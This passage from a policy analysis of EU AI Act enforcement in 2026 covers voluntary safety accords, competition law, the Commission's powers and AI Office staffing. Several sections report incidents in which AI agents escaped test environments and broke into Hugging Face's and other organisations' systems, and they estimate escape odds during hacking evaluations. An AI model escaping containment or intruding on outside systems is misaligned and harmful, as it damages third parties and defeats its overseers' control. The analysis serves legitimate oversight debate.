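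| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks, limits on intolerable risk | Frameworks by February 2025 | Anyone can check whether a framework exists | None |
| Call for control, 22 September 2026 | 21 countries and the Commission | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible international body | None | The proposed body would verify compliance | None yet |
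| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditor hired by the company; review by its board | None |
| Paris call, 9 November 2026 | Governments, developers and others; still open | Common evaluation framework, public repository, incident alerts | None announced | Independent evaluation; no body to check the promises | None |

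Companies may still have reasons to keep such promises. Breaking one in public could strengthen the case for a law, and it might also matter in court. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If people harmed by the hack sued the developer, they could cite the accord as a description of what a careful company does. The developer would reply that a voluntary pledge does not define its legal duties, and courts have yet to settle the point. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, however, told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

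### When safety cooperation may break competition law

Several of these agreements call for competitors to meet and agree on common standards, and some of the companies' leaders also want to slow development together. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU forbids agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. The article lists agreements that limit technical development as an example. A prohibited agreement is void, and the Commission can fine each participant up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, more than three times the percentage in the AI Act.

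The Commission has applied this rule to technology meant to protect the public. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission accepted other parts of the carmakers' cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

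The same distinction could apply to frontier developers. If four of them develop a common hacking test, publish it and let anyone use it, they probably face little risk under competition law. If they also agree that none of them will test more thoroughly than that, they are doing much the same as the carmakers, and enforcing competition law would protect safety. They should also avoid exchanging prices or launch dates at safety meetings.

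An agreement to slow development is harder to judge. Suppose the four developers agree not to train a more capable hacking model for six months, so that hospitals can repair their software. The agreement limits technical development, but Article 101(3) allows a restriction that meets four conditions. It must bring a benefit such as technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of that benefit, go no further than necessary and leave room for competition.

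The developers would have to prove all four. They could argue that the agreement is necessary because a company that paused alone would lose customers to the others. The consumer condition may be harder to meet. Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society count if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers in the market. Hospital patients benefit from fewer break-ins, but many never buy access to a frontier model.

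The competition lawyer Huijts sees the greatest danger in agreements that restrict innovation or disadvantage new competitors. Even a sensible safety standard could disadvantage new competitors. An audit costing €20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were €20 billion, but 40% if it were €50 million. The large companies could reduce this problem by applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models, as the AI Act does, and by letting smaller developers help write the standard. Huijts concludes that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not make it harder for companies to enter the market or grow.

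Von der Leyen's support for pacing the frontier gives developers no immunity from Article 101, even though she heads the Commission, which enforces it. Under the EU courts' case law, companies escape Article 101 if legislation leaves them no choice, but not if a government merely urges them to cooperate. The Commission can, however, issue informal guidance letters on new questions of competition law. A letter describing which safety agreements it considers acceptable would give the companies a firmer basis for talks than her invitation did.

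## The Commission's enforcement powers and the incidents of 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, require them to change or withdraw a model, and fine them. The first serious test of these powers comes from incidents that happened shortly before the powers took effect. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because the harm in both cases came from tests rather than from products on sale.

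### What the Commission can do

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Protection for the provider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs documents or answers to check compliance, or the Scientific Panel has asked for them | The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline | A fine for not answering, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
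| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk at EU level needs investigating | The AI Office must consult the AI Board; the Commission must give reasons and a deadline | A fine for refusing access |
| Require measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The provider can be heard, and may offer binding commitments on systemic risk | New safeguards, restricted sales, withdrawal or recall; a fine for ignoring the request |
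| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules or refused one of the steps above, intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, access to the file, court review | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the hacking model were on sale and the AI Office doubted the provider's claim that the model could not break into well-defended networks, the Office would normally begin by asking for the full test logs. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards before making a formal demand.

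If the logs are inconclusive, the Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, access can include the model's weights, the servers that run it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it works. The Commission may also set minimum connection speeds, which matter because an evaluator who wanted 370 runs would need 37 days if the provider allowed only ten a day.

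When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, which is probably necessary because most experienced evaluators have worked with developers. The provider being evaluated may object to an expert it thinks lacks the required skill or independence.

A foreign government can still delay EU testing of a model. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. Those negotiations were not a formal demand under Article 92, so they don't show how a provider would respond to one.

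Under Article 93, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can directly require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers. The clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. To make the hacking model's provider strengthen its filters, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can restrict or withdraw a model without that step, although a court would probably ask why it had chosen the harshest measure before testing the model.

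The provider might instead offer to connect the model to network scanners only for customers whose identity it has checked. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the legal-text site Springlex (2024), adds the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product law, including the right to know the reasons for a measure.

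The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence is convincing at first sight. Article 93 does not mention such interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that only Parliament and the Council could grant.

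### How large a fine could be

The 3% limit sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover above €500 million, because 3% of that amount is €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours companies that grow quickly. If the developer's turnover has since tripled, €600 million is only 1% of its current turnover.

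Some newspapers give a higher figure. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, which covers the July incidents, gives 7% of turnover as the maximum fine for breaches of the Act. Legal 500 explains that this maximum applies to prohibited practices. These include systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The 7% figure is more than double the limit for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

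Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file if they promise to keep it confidential. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

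The timing of the July incidents is also a problem, because the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaching them. OpenAI could object to a fine imposed retroactively. The Commission would have an easier case if a failure continued into August, or if a company gave a misleading answer to a later request.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Commission can use these powers on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel under Article 90. The Panel can issue an alert about a concrete risk at EU level or a model it thinks belongs in the systemic-risk category. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority must approve the alert, which must state the facts and the reasons for concern.

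An alert needs 31 votes if all 60 panel members take part. Twenty members, a third of the panel, can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse. An alert doesn't force the Office to act either. But after an accident, the Office would find it hard to explain why it had ignored a written warning from 31 experts it had chosen.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission meant to rely on these alerts to help it monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission appointed the Panel only on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

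On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to the European Commission, the meeting also covered how well people can monitor models and whether models can improve themselves. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, states that the experts told the Commission they were worried both that leading developers were investing in more powerful models while their security practices remained inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported. Neither account mentions an alert.

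### When the test itself does the damage

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the attacker at Hugging Face as an agent powered by two OpenAI models, while ECO reports that the two models produced more than 700 agents acting together. The agents had left a test environment meant to contain them, and the break-in also affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny.

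Such incidents are a hard case for a law meant to prevent harm, because the testing itself can cause harm. The maker of the CV tool can test it on old job applications, and nobody loses a job if it fails. But a hacking test runs a model with an attacker's tools and few safeguards, so the model can hurt outsiders if it escapes the test environment, and making the test more realistic increases that danger.

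Showing a success rate below 1% takes 370 clean runs. If each run carried a 0.1% chance that the model escapes, a company that made those runs would have a 31% chance of at least one escape. An audit of the finished model before release would come too late to prevent an escape during testing, so someone would have to check the test environment before the tests begin.

### What the Commission knew

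At a briefing on 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes these notifications as voluntary. The officials expected more information and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

By November, Henna Virkkunen sounded less satisfied. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes her telling journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received reports but had no complete picture, and that it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

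Virkkunen's account and the officials' could both be true, since the two companies may have reported the best-known cases themselves while journalists found others. She did not specify which incidents the Commission had read about first, and she said other companies had also had incidents. At the Panel's October meeting she had mentioned some at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

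Virkkunen also said in Lisbon that companies must always report any incident, but the Act requires them to report only serious ones. The break-in at Hugging Face might count as serious if the agents took personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If they had taken only model files, that would depend on whether the loss counted as serious harm to property.

The Code, which both companies have signed, is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the five days do not start until the company knows that its model was involved, which somewhat rewards companies for not knowing. A company that monitors its agents carefully may have to report weeks earlier than one that learns of its model's involvement from a journalist a month later.

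### Requests for information, and what they are not

The Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office just before its powers began. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* later put the Office's total staff at around 125. The Commission also opened a tool for users and another through which companies' employees can confidentially report suspected violations, such as an unreported escape, directly to the regulator. Independent en Español's *UE actuará contra deepfakes generados con IA, imágenes ilícitas y hackeos* reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations.

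Researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information". The term resembles one in EU competition law, where a company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only for a false or misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such exception, so a model provider that ignored a request under Article 91 would risk a fine.

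More than 30 companies received requests, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese firms and that the Commission has not published the list. It asked about three main subjects:

- how the companies keep their models secure, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of;
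- how they use outside experts to test the models;
- how they monitor the models once these are on the market.

Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The question about test environments shows that the AI Office was already looking at the weakness behind the July incidents, though it put its questions to the whole industry.

By 9 November, eleven weeks after the Office sent its requests, all the companies had replied and the Office was still analysing their answers. During those weeks, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. A small office understandably takes time to read long technical answers, but a company's description of its safeguards may be out of date by the time the Office finishes reading it.

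On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves, asking how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. The Office still had to ask for the number of incidents more than three months after the first briefings, which suggests that the earlier reports were far from complete.

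Press accounts disagree about whether the Commission has opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as investigating both companies, and Punto Informatico reports that the Commission has opened an investigation. The New Indian Express calls the requests for information a preliminary step that can lead to investigations. Virkkunen's explanation in Lisbon supports this more cautious description. She said that the first actions are always requests for information and that it is also possible to begin investigations.

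The AI Office is investigating in the everyday sense, since it is collecting facts about particular incidents. The decisive legal step is the opening of proceedings that may end in a fine. If the Commission opens proceedings and then finds no grounds for a penalty, it must adopt a formal decision to close them. A request for information, by contrast, requires no suspicion of a breach and can end without any decision. By early December the Commission had announced no proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic and no finding that either had broken the Act.

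Reports also differ on the order of events. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews as reporting that the Office sent requests to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These were probably the August requests, since Boursorama names both companies among the recipients. Punto Informatico instead presents the requests as following the Scientific Panel's advice, but if the Office sent them in August, they cannot have resulted from the October meeting.

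### Whether the Act covers testing

Virkkunen says that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, quoted by Bot Mutiny, in which the Commission will not enforce the rules in the testing phase but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the rules apply from the testing phase if a provider's loss of control affects the internal market.

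Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, read it the same way. They consider this a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected and want the EU to close it.

Scannell's reading starts from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of systems and models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face, because an agent breaking into a server doesn't count as supply.

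The term "putting into service" does not help the Commission much either. The Act uses it only for AI systems that a provider supplies for their intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in at Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to apply the term to an agent that escapes during development.

The official's argument about effects on the EU market has some basis in the definition of systemic risk, which includes a significant impact on that market. But that definition determines which risks a provider must manage, while Article 2(8) determines when the provider's duties apply. An escaped agent can do great damage in the EU even if no one has placed it on the EU market.

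An exception in Article 2(8) might help the Commission. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's network is no longer in a laboratory. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. That definition fits a planned trial, not an accident. The Commission could reply that it would be absurd to regulate a careful trial but exempt a laboratory test that goes wrong and harms outsiders. EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, so they could accept this argument, but they would have to stretch the definition a long way.

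The case for covering the whole life cycle is stronger. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission once they know a model will reach the compute threshold, and they can know this before training begins. A law that had no effect before release could not require notice that early. Scannell's side could answer that the legislators wrote an express rule for notification because the other duties start later.

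The Code is consistent with Virkkunen's position. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act.

The text supports a claim over testing in two situations better than it supports a claim over all testing. The first is testing a model that is already on the market. The exclusion covers only testing before a model goes on the market, so the provider can no longer rely on it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines widen this category by treating everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model. Suppose the provider has sold the hacking model since March and in July tests a version with three more months of training. Under the guidelines, that version belongs to a model already on sale, so the duties apply. If it came from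 a new main training run, the provider could rely on the exclusion. A court could reject the guidelines, but they give the Commission a workable argument.

The other situation is when the provider later releases the model that escaped. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that developers must "have addressed" safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. The Commission could then ask whether the provider had dealt with the causes of the escape, and whether the model might escape its controls again while a customer was using it. This would hold the provider accountable for the development phase, but only after the harm had occurred.

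How much of the case the Commission can pursue may therefore depend on the answer to the 6 November question about which models caused the incidents. One of the two OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face could fall under the Act and the other outside it. The questions are probably lawful either way, because both companies have models on the EU market and the Commission may ask for any information it needs to check whether they comply.

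### Models that never leave the company

A developer may also use a model for its own work for months without releasing it. If the hacking model's provider used it to repair the company's software every night, this would no longer be ordinary testing, but customers would still have no access to the model.

Recital 97 of the Act exempts a model that a provider uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission concludes from this in its guidelines that internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential for a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

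On that view, a model that writes much of the code for the provider's chatbot could be covered before anyone outside the company has used it. So could an internal agent that copied the passwords of people in the EU. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because a recital cannot create a duty and the definition of "placing on the market" still requires someone to supply the model. A provider can also describe internal work as testing more easily than an outsider can prove otherwise.

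Even if the courts accepted the Commission's widest reading, the Commission's strongest measures would fit these cases badly. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model keeps it away from customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being run by OpenAI's own testers. The Commission could in principle demand a safer test environment as a form of mitigation, but it would first have to evaluate the model and find serious concern about a systemic risk. By then the developer might be testing a newer model.

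## Whether reliance on developers' cooperation weakens the regulator

The Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had caused, and it had learned of some from the press. Critics see a general weakness behind such cases, which they could argue as follows:

1. To judge a frontier model, a regulator needs access and knowledge that the developer holds.
2. The regulator cannot replace these with its own.
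3. Developers can limit what they share, and can delay a model in the EU or withhold it altogether.
4. Standards therefore settle at whatever level the developers accept.

Suppose the AI Office wants the hacking model's developer to make 370 test runs instead of ten. The developer replies that each run takes a day and that a long delay might force it to leave Europe out of the launch. If the Office can't check how long a run takes and fears that Europe will be left out, it may settle for thirty runs.

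### Dependence and regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Later writers called this regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss defined capture more strictly, as an industry repeatedly and intentionally steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

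A regulator can need information from an industry without being captured by it. A tax office relies on what taxpayers declare, but taxpayers have not captured it. If the AI Office accepts thirty runs because it can't check the developer's claim, it is dependent on the developer. If an official knows the claim is false and accepts it in the hope of a job at the company, that is evidence of capture. Hiring more engineers would help with dependence. Preventing capture calls for limits on officials' later employment and for publishing the reasons for decisions.

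Officials can also adopt an industry's outlook without improper motives. RTÉ reported that more than 70 scientists asked Ursula von der Leyen to retract a statement that AI would approach human reasoning within a year. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" and asked her to seek impartial evidence. Repeating a company's forecast does not prove capture, since the forecast may be right, but a Commission that can't test such claims has trouble distinguishing good forecasts from marketing.

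There is good evidence that the AI Office depends on developers, and much less that they have captured it.

### What the AI Office has to work with

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). More than 40 worked in the safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, and most of those had technical backgrounds. Press counts for the unit from late July are slightly lower, at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The tportal article adds that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

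The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people in August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Those posts may be largely for the 38 additional staff the Commission announced when its powers began. If so, most of those staff were not yet at work.

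Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which uses figures from autumn 2025, explains why recruitment is slow. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers can easily earn seven figures. Hiring also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
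| Staff in 2025 | More than 125 | About 250, of whom about 90 were technical |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical posts |
| Power to fine developers | Yes, from August 2026 | No |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion takes in €46.5 million in about twenty hours.

The European Commission (2026) also hires specialists on temporary contracts, which last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. An engineer who has spent six years learning how developers test their models must then look for work, and developers are obvious employers. This gives her a reason to avoid antagonizing them, though it doesn't make her lenient.

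The Office also buys expertise. Its €9.08 million tender has six lots, five of which cover particular risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The group will give the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The European Commission's tender, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, so developers can't train their models to pass them.

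But the Office buys from the same small group of evaluators that developers invite in. FAR.AI's partners include SecureBio, which also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, retelling a Politico article, reports that the Office has hired specialists from METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. These evaluators know the models well, but they depend on developers for early access.

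### Checking costs less than building

The gap in resources matters less if the Office only has to check the developer's work. Take the model with 200 billion parameters, whose training needed 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the Office makes 370 hacking runs and the model writes a million tokens in each. At two operations per parameter and token, the runs need

370 × (1 × 10^6) × 2 × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 operations,

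which is about one eighty-thousandth of the training compute. The Office could afford that many times over. Its real constraints are the engineers who build the practice network and draw out the model's full ability, and access to the model itself.

The Office cannot reconstruct the model's history on its own, including which warnings staff saw and what happened in earlier versions. It can demand documents about that history, but an official can't ask for a particular log she doesn't know exists.

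The AI Office may also learn of violations from developers' employees and business customers. Its reporting tool for employees lets them answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89. The Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers, so ordinary users can't use it for this purpose. An employee who fears dismissal may still stay silent, and a business customer sees only how the model behaves in its own product.

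Outsiders sometimes find incidents on their own. El Cronista's *UN* mentions 2026 security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system that independent researchers discovered before the technology companies did. The claim that a regulator cannot replace developers' knowledge is therefore roughly right about a model's training history but too strong about its abilities.

### Keeping a model out of Europe

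Technology companies have often released AI products late in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after the Irish data-protection authority asked for more information. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed EU competition rules for digital platforms. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images excludes companies and individuals based in the EU.

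These cases show that withholding is a real option. But all three began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and the disputes were mainly about data protection and competition, so they don't show that a demand for safety tests would drive a developer away. Threats to leave can also be bluffs. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

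The EU has about 450 million consumers and, according to a recruitment notice on the Future of Life Institute's website, is the world's largest consumer market for AI. Suppose a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit there. Staying away for three months would cost it €500 million, so it would be unlikely to leave to avoid a €20 million testing programme. It might leave if the Commission demanded something that would damage its business everywhere, such as publishing a training method that keeps it ahead of its rivals. The threat to withhold a model should therefore work better against demands for disclosure or redesign than against demands for tests.

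### The American order of June 2026

A US government decision can also end European access to a model. In June 2026, an American order against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, tportal reported. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, describes a suspension for "non-US users", which matches the order's target but understates its effect.

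The Council called the decision a significant step towards making it normal to cut off access to foreign services. The European AI Forum asked the Commission to urge Washington to reconsider and called for tripling public investment in European models.

The case supports the worry about access, but the American government was responsible rather than the developer. Anthropic lost customers itself, so it was not withholding the models to gain leverage over Brussels. It had also offered ENISA access to Mythos, but American restrictions delayed that access. A similar order could stop a willing developer from giving access to the AI Office's evaluators, who must be EU citizens. The Commission's harshest measure, withdrawing a model from the European market, would also have little effect if Washington had already cut off Europe's access to it.

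The US government can pressure the Commission in other ways. The Trump administration reacted strongly in July when the EU fined Google under its competition rules for digital platforms, according to Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told the paper he feared that Washington would treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A well-staffed AI Office would still face this pressure, because the Commission also has to weigh trade and defence.

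### Do standards settle at what developers accept?

What a developer accepts depends on what happens if it refuses. It may accept only tests it already runs if refusing has no consequences, but it will accept far more if refusing brings an evaluation by the Commission and a possible fine of €600 million. Developers' consent to a standard is therefore weak evidence that the standard is low.

The Code's drafters strengthened its provisions on outside evaluation but weakened those on publication. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) and other negotiators of the Act asked Virkkunen in March 2025 to reject, if necessary, any code that did not reflect the Act's core principles. The final text restored some attention to the risks that earlier drafts had downgraded. Because the drafting was confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter led to this change.

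Enforcement will be a better test of whether relying on developers' cooperation weakens the regulator. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph thinks the proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously. The team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases.

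The AI Office has taken a gentler approach. In the year before its powers began, it held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Four months after gaining those powers, it had opened no proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

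Four months is too little time to prove that the Office is giving way. Christoph suggests looking at how its talks with providers end. If the talks produce binding commitments, such as a fixed number of test runs, they are working as enforcement. If they produce vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid a confrontation.

### What a regulator loses without cooperation

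A regulator that keeps its distance from developers runs the opposite risk of not understanding what it regulates. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. An AI Office that never spoke to developers might forbid the hacking model to use network scanners just as new models stopped needing them. The rule would burden honest network administrators while hardly slowing criminals.

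Regulators can also lose information by punishing people who volunteer it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public. If every such report led to a large fine, the next company might keep quiet. Suppose a company that reports an incident expects a penalty F. If it hides the incident, the regulator finds out anyway with probability q and imposes a larger penalty G. A company that cares only about money will report if

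F < q × G.

Suppose a company would lose €600 million if a problem it hid were discovered, and the chance of discovery is 10%. It will report the problem as long as it expects to pay less than €60 million for doing so. If whistleblowers and independent tests raise the chance to 50%, that limit rises to €300 million. A regulator with its own sources can therefore be stricter without losing voluntary reports, while one that depends entirely on the company must offer something close to immunity to get them.

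Friendly talks with developers can make a regulator lenient, as critics say, but ending the talks would not fix that. Cooperation works best when the company expects the regulator to discover a false answer.

### Leverage through reusable evaluations

In an earlier essay, Christoph argued that the EU influences other countries more by making its requirements easy to reuse than by imposing bans. With the common reporting format he proposes, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could decide whether an evaluation was good enough without ordering another. Otherwise, he warns, a developer may have to prepare five packages for five jurisdictions.

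Suppose each package costs €10 million and adapting a common one costs €1 million. Five separate packages would cost €50 million, while one common package with four adaptations would cost €14 million. A common format also gives the developer less reason to avoid Europe. Leaving the EU would save €10 million under separate rules but only €1 million under a common format, because the developer would still have to do the rest of the work for the other four jurisdictions.

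This is a persuasive answer to the fear that developers will withhold models to escape paperwork, but it does less to raise the standard itself. A format that records how many runs a company made doesn't require it to make more, and keeping the package cheap could discourage long tests. Christoph also concedes that countries with their own AI industries may prefer domestic checks even if they cost more. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, may well be one of them.

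At a conference in New York in September, some supporters of regulation went further and argued that training a frontier model costs so much that companies will adopt the strictest standard everywhere instead of building a separate version for each jurisdiction. This is plausible for duties that affect training. But a company can change filters, features and release dates by region without training a new model, as the late European launches showed.

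### What the Boeing 737 MAX teaches

Von der Leyen compared AI evaluation with aircraft testing and said that the EU and the US could lead in AI as they do in aviation safety. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a regulator that can refuse approval can depend on what the manufacturer discloses.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees carry out certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees therefore checked much of the evidence for the MAX, eventually including work on MCAS.

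During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on one sensor, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful it had become. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain the system. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

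Dependence and possible capture both contributed. The FAA could not assess a change it did not fully understand. A congressional investigation also described cases, some involving other aircraft features, in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

The US grounded the MAX for twenty months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to let pilots overpower it. A 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, lets the FAA approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf, and bars manufacturers from pressuring them. The FAA also took over the final sign-off of each new MAX, a task it began to share with Boeing again in September 2025.

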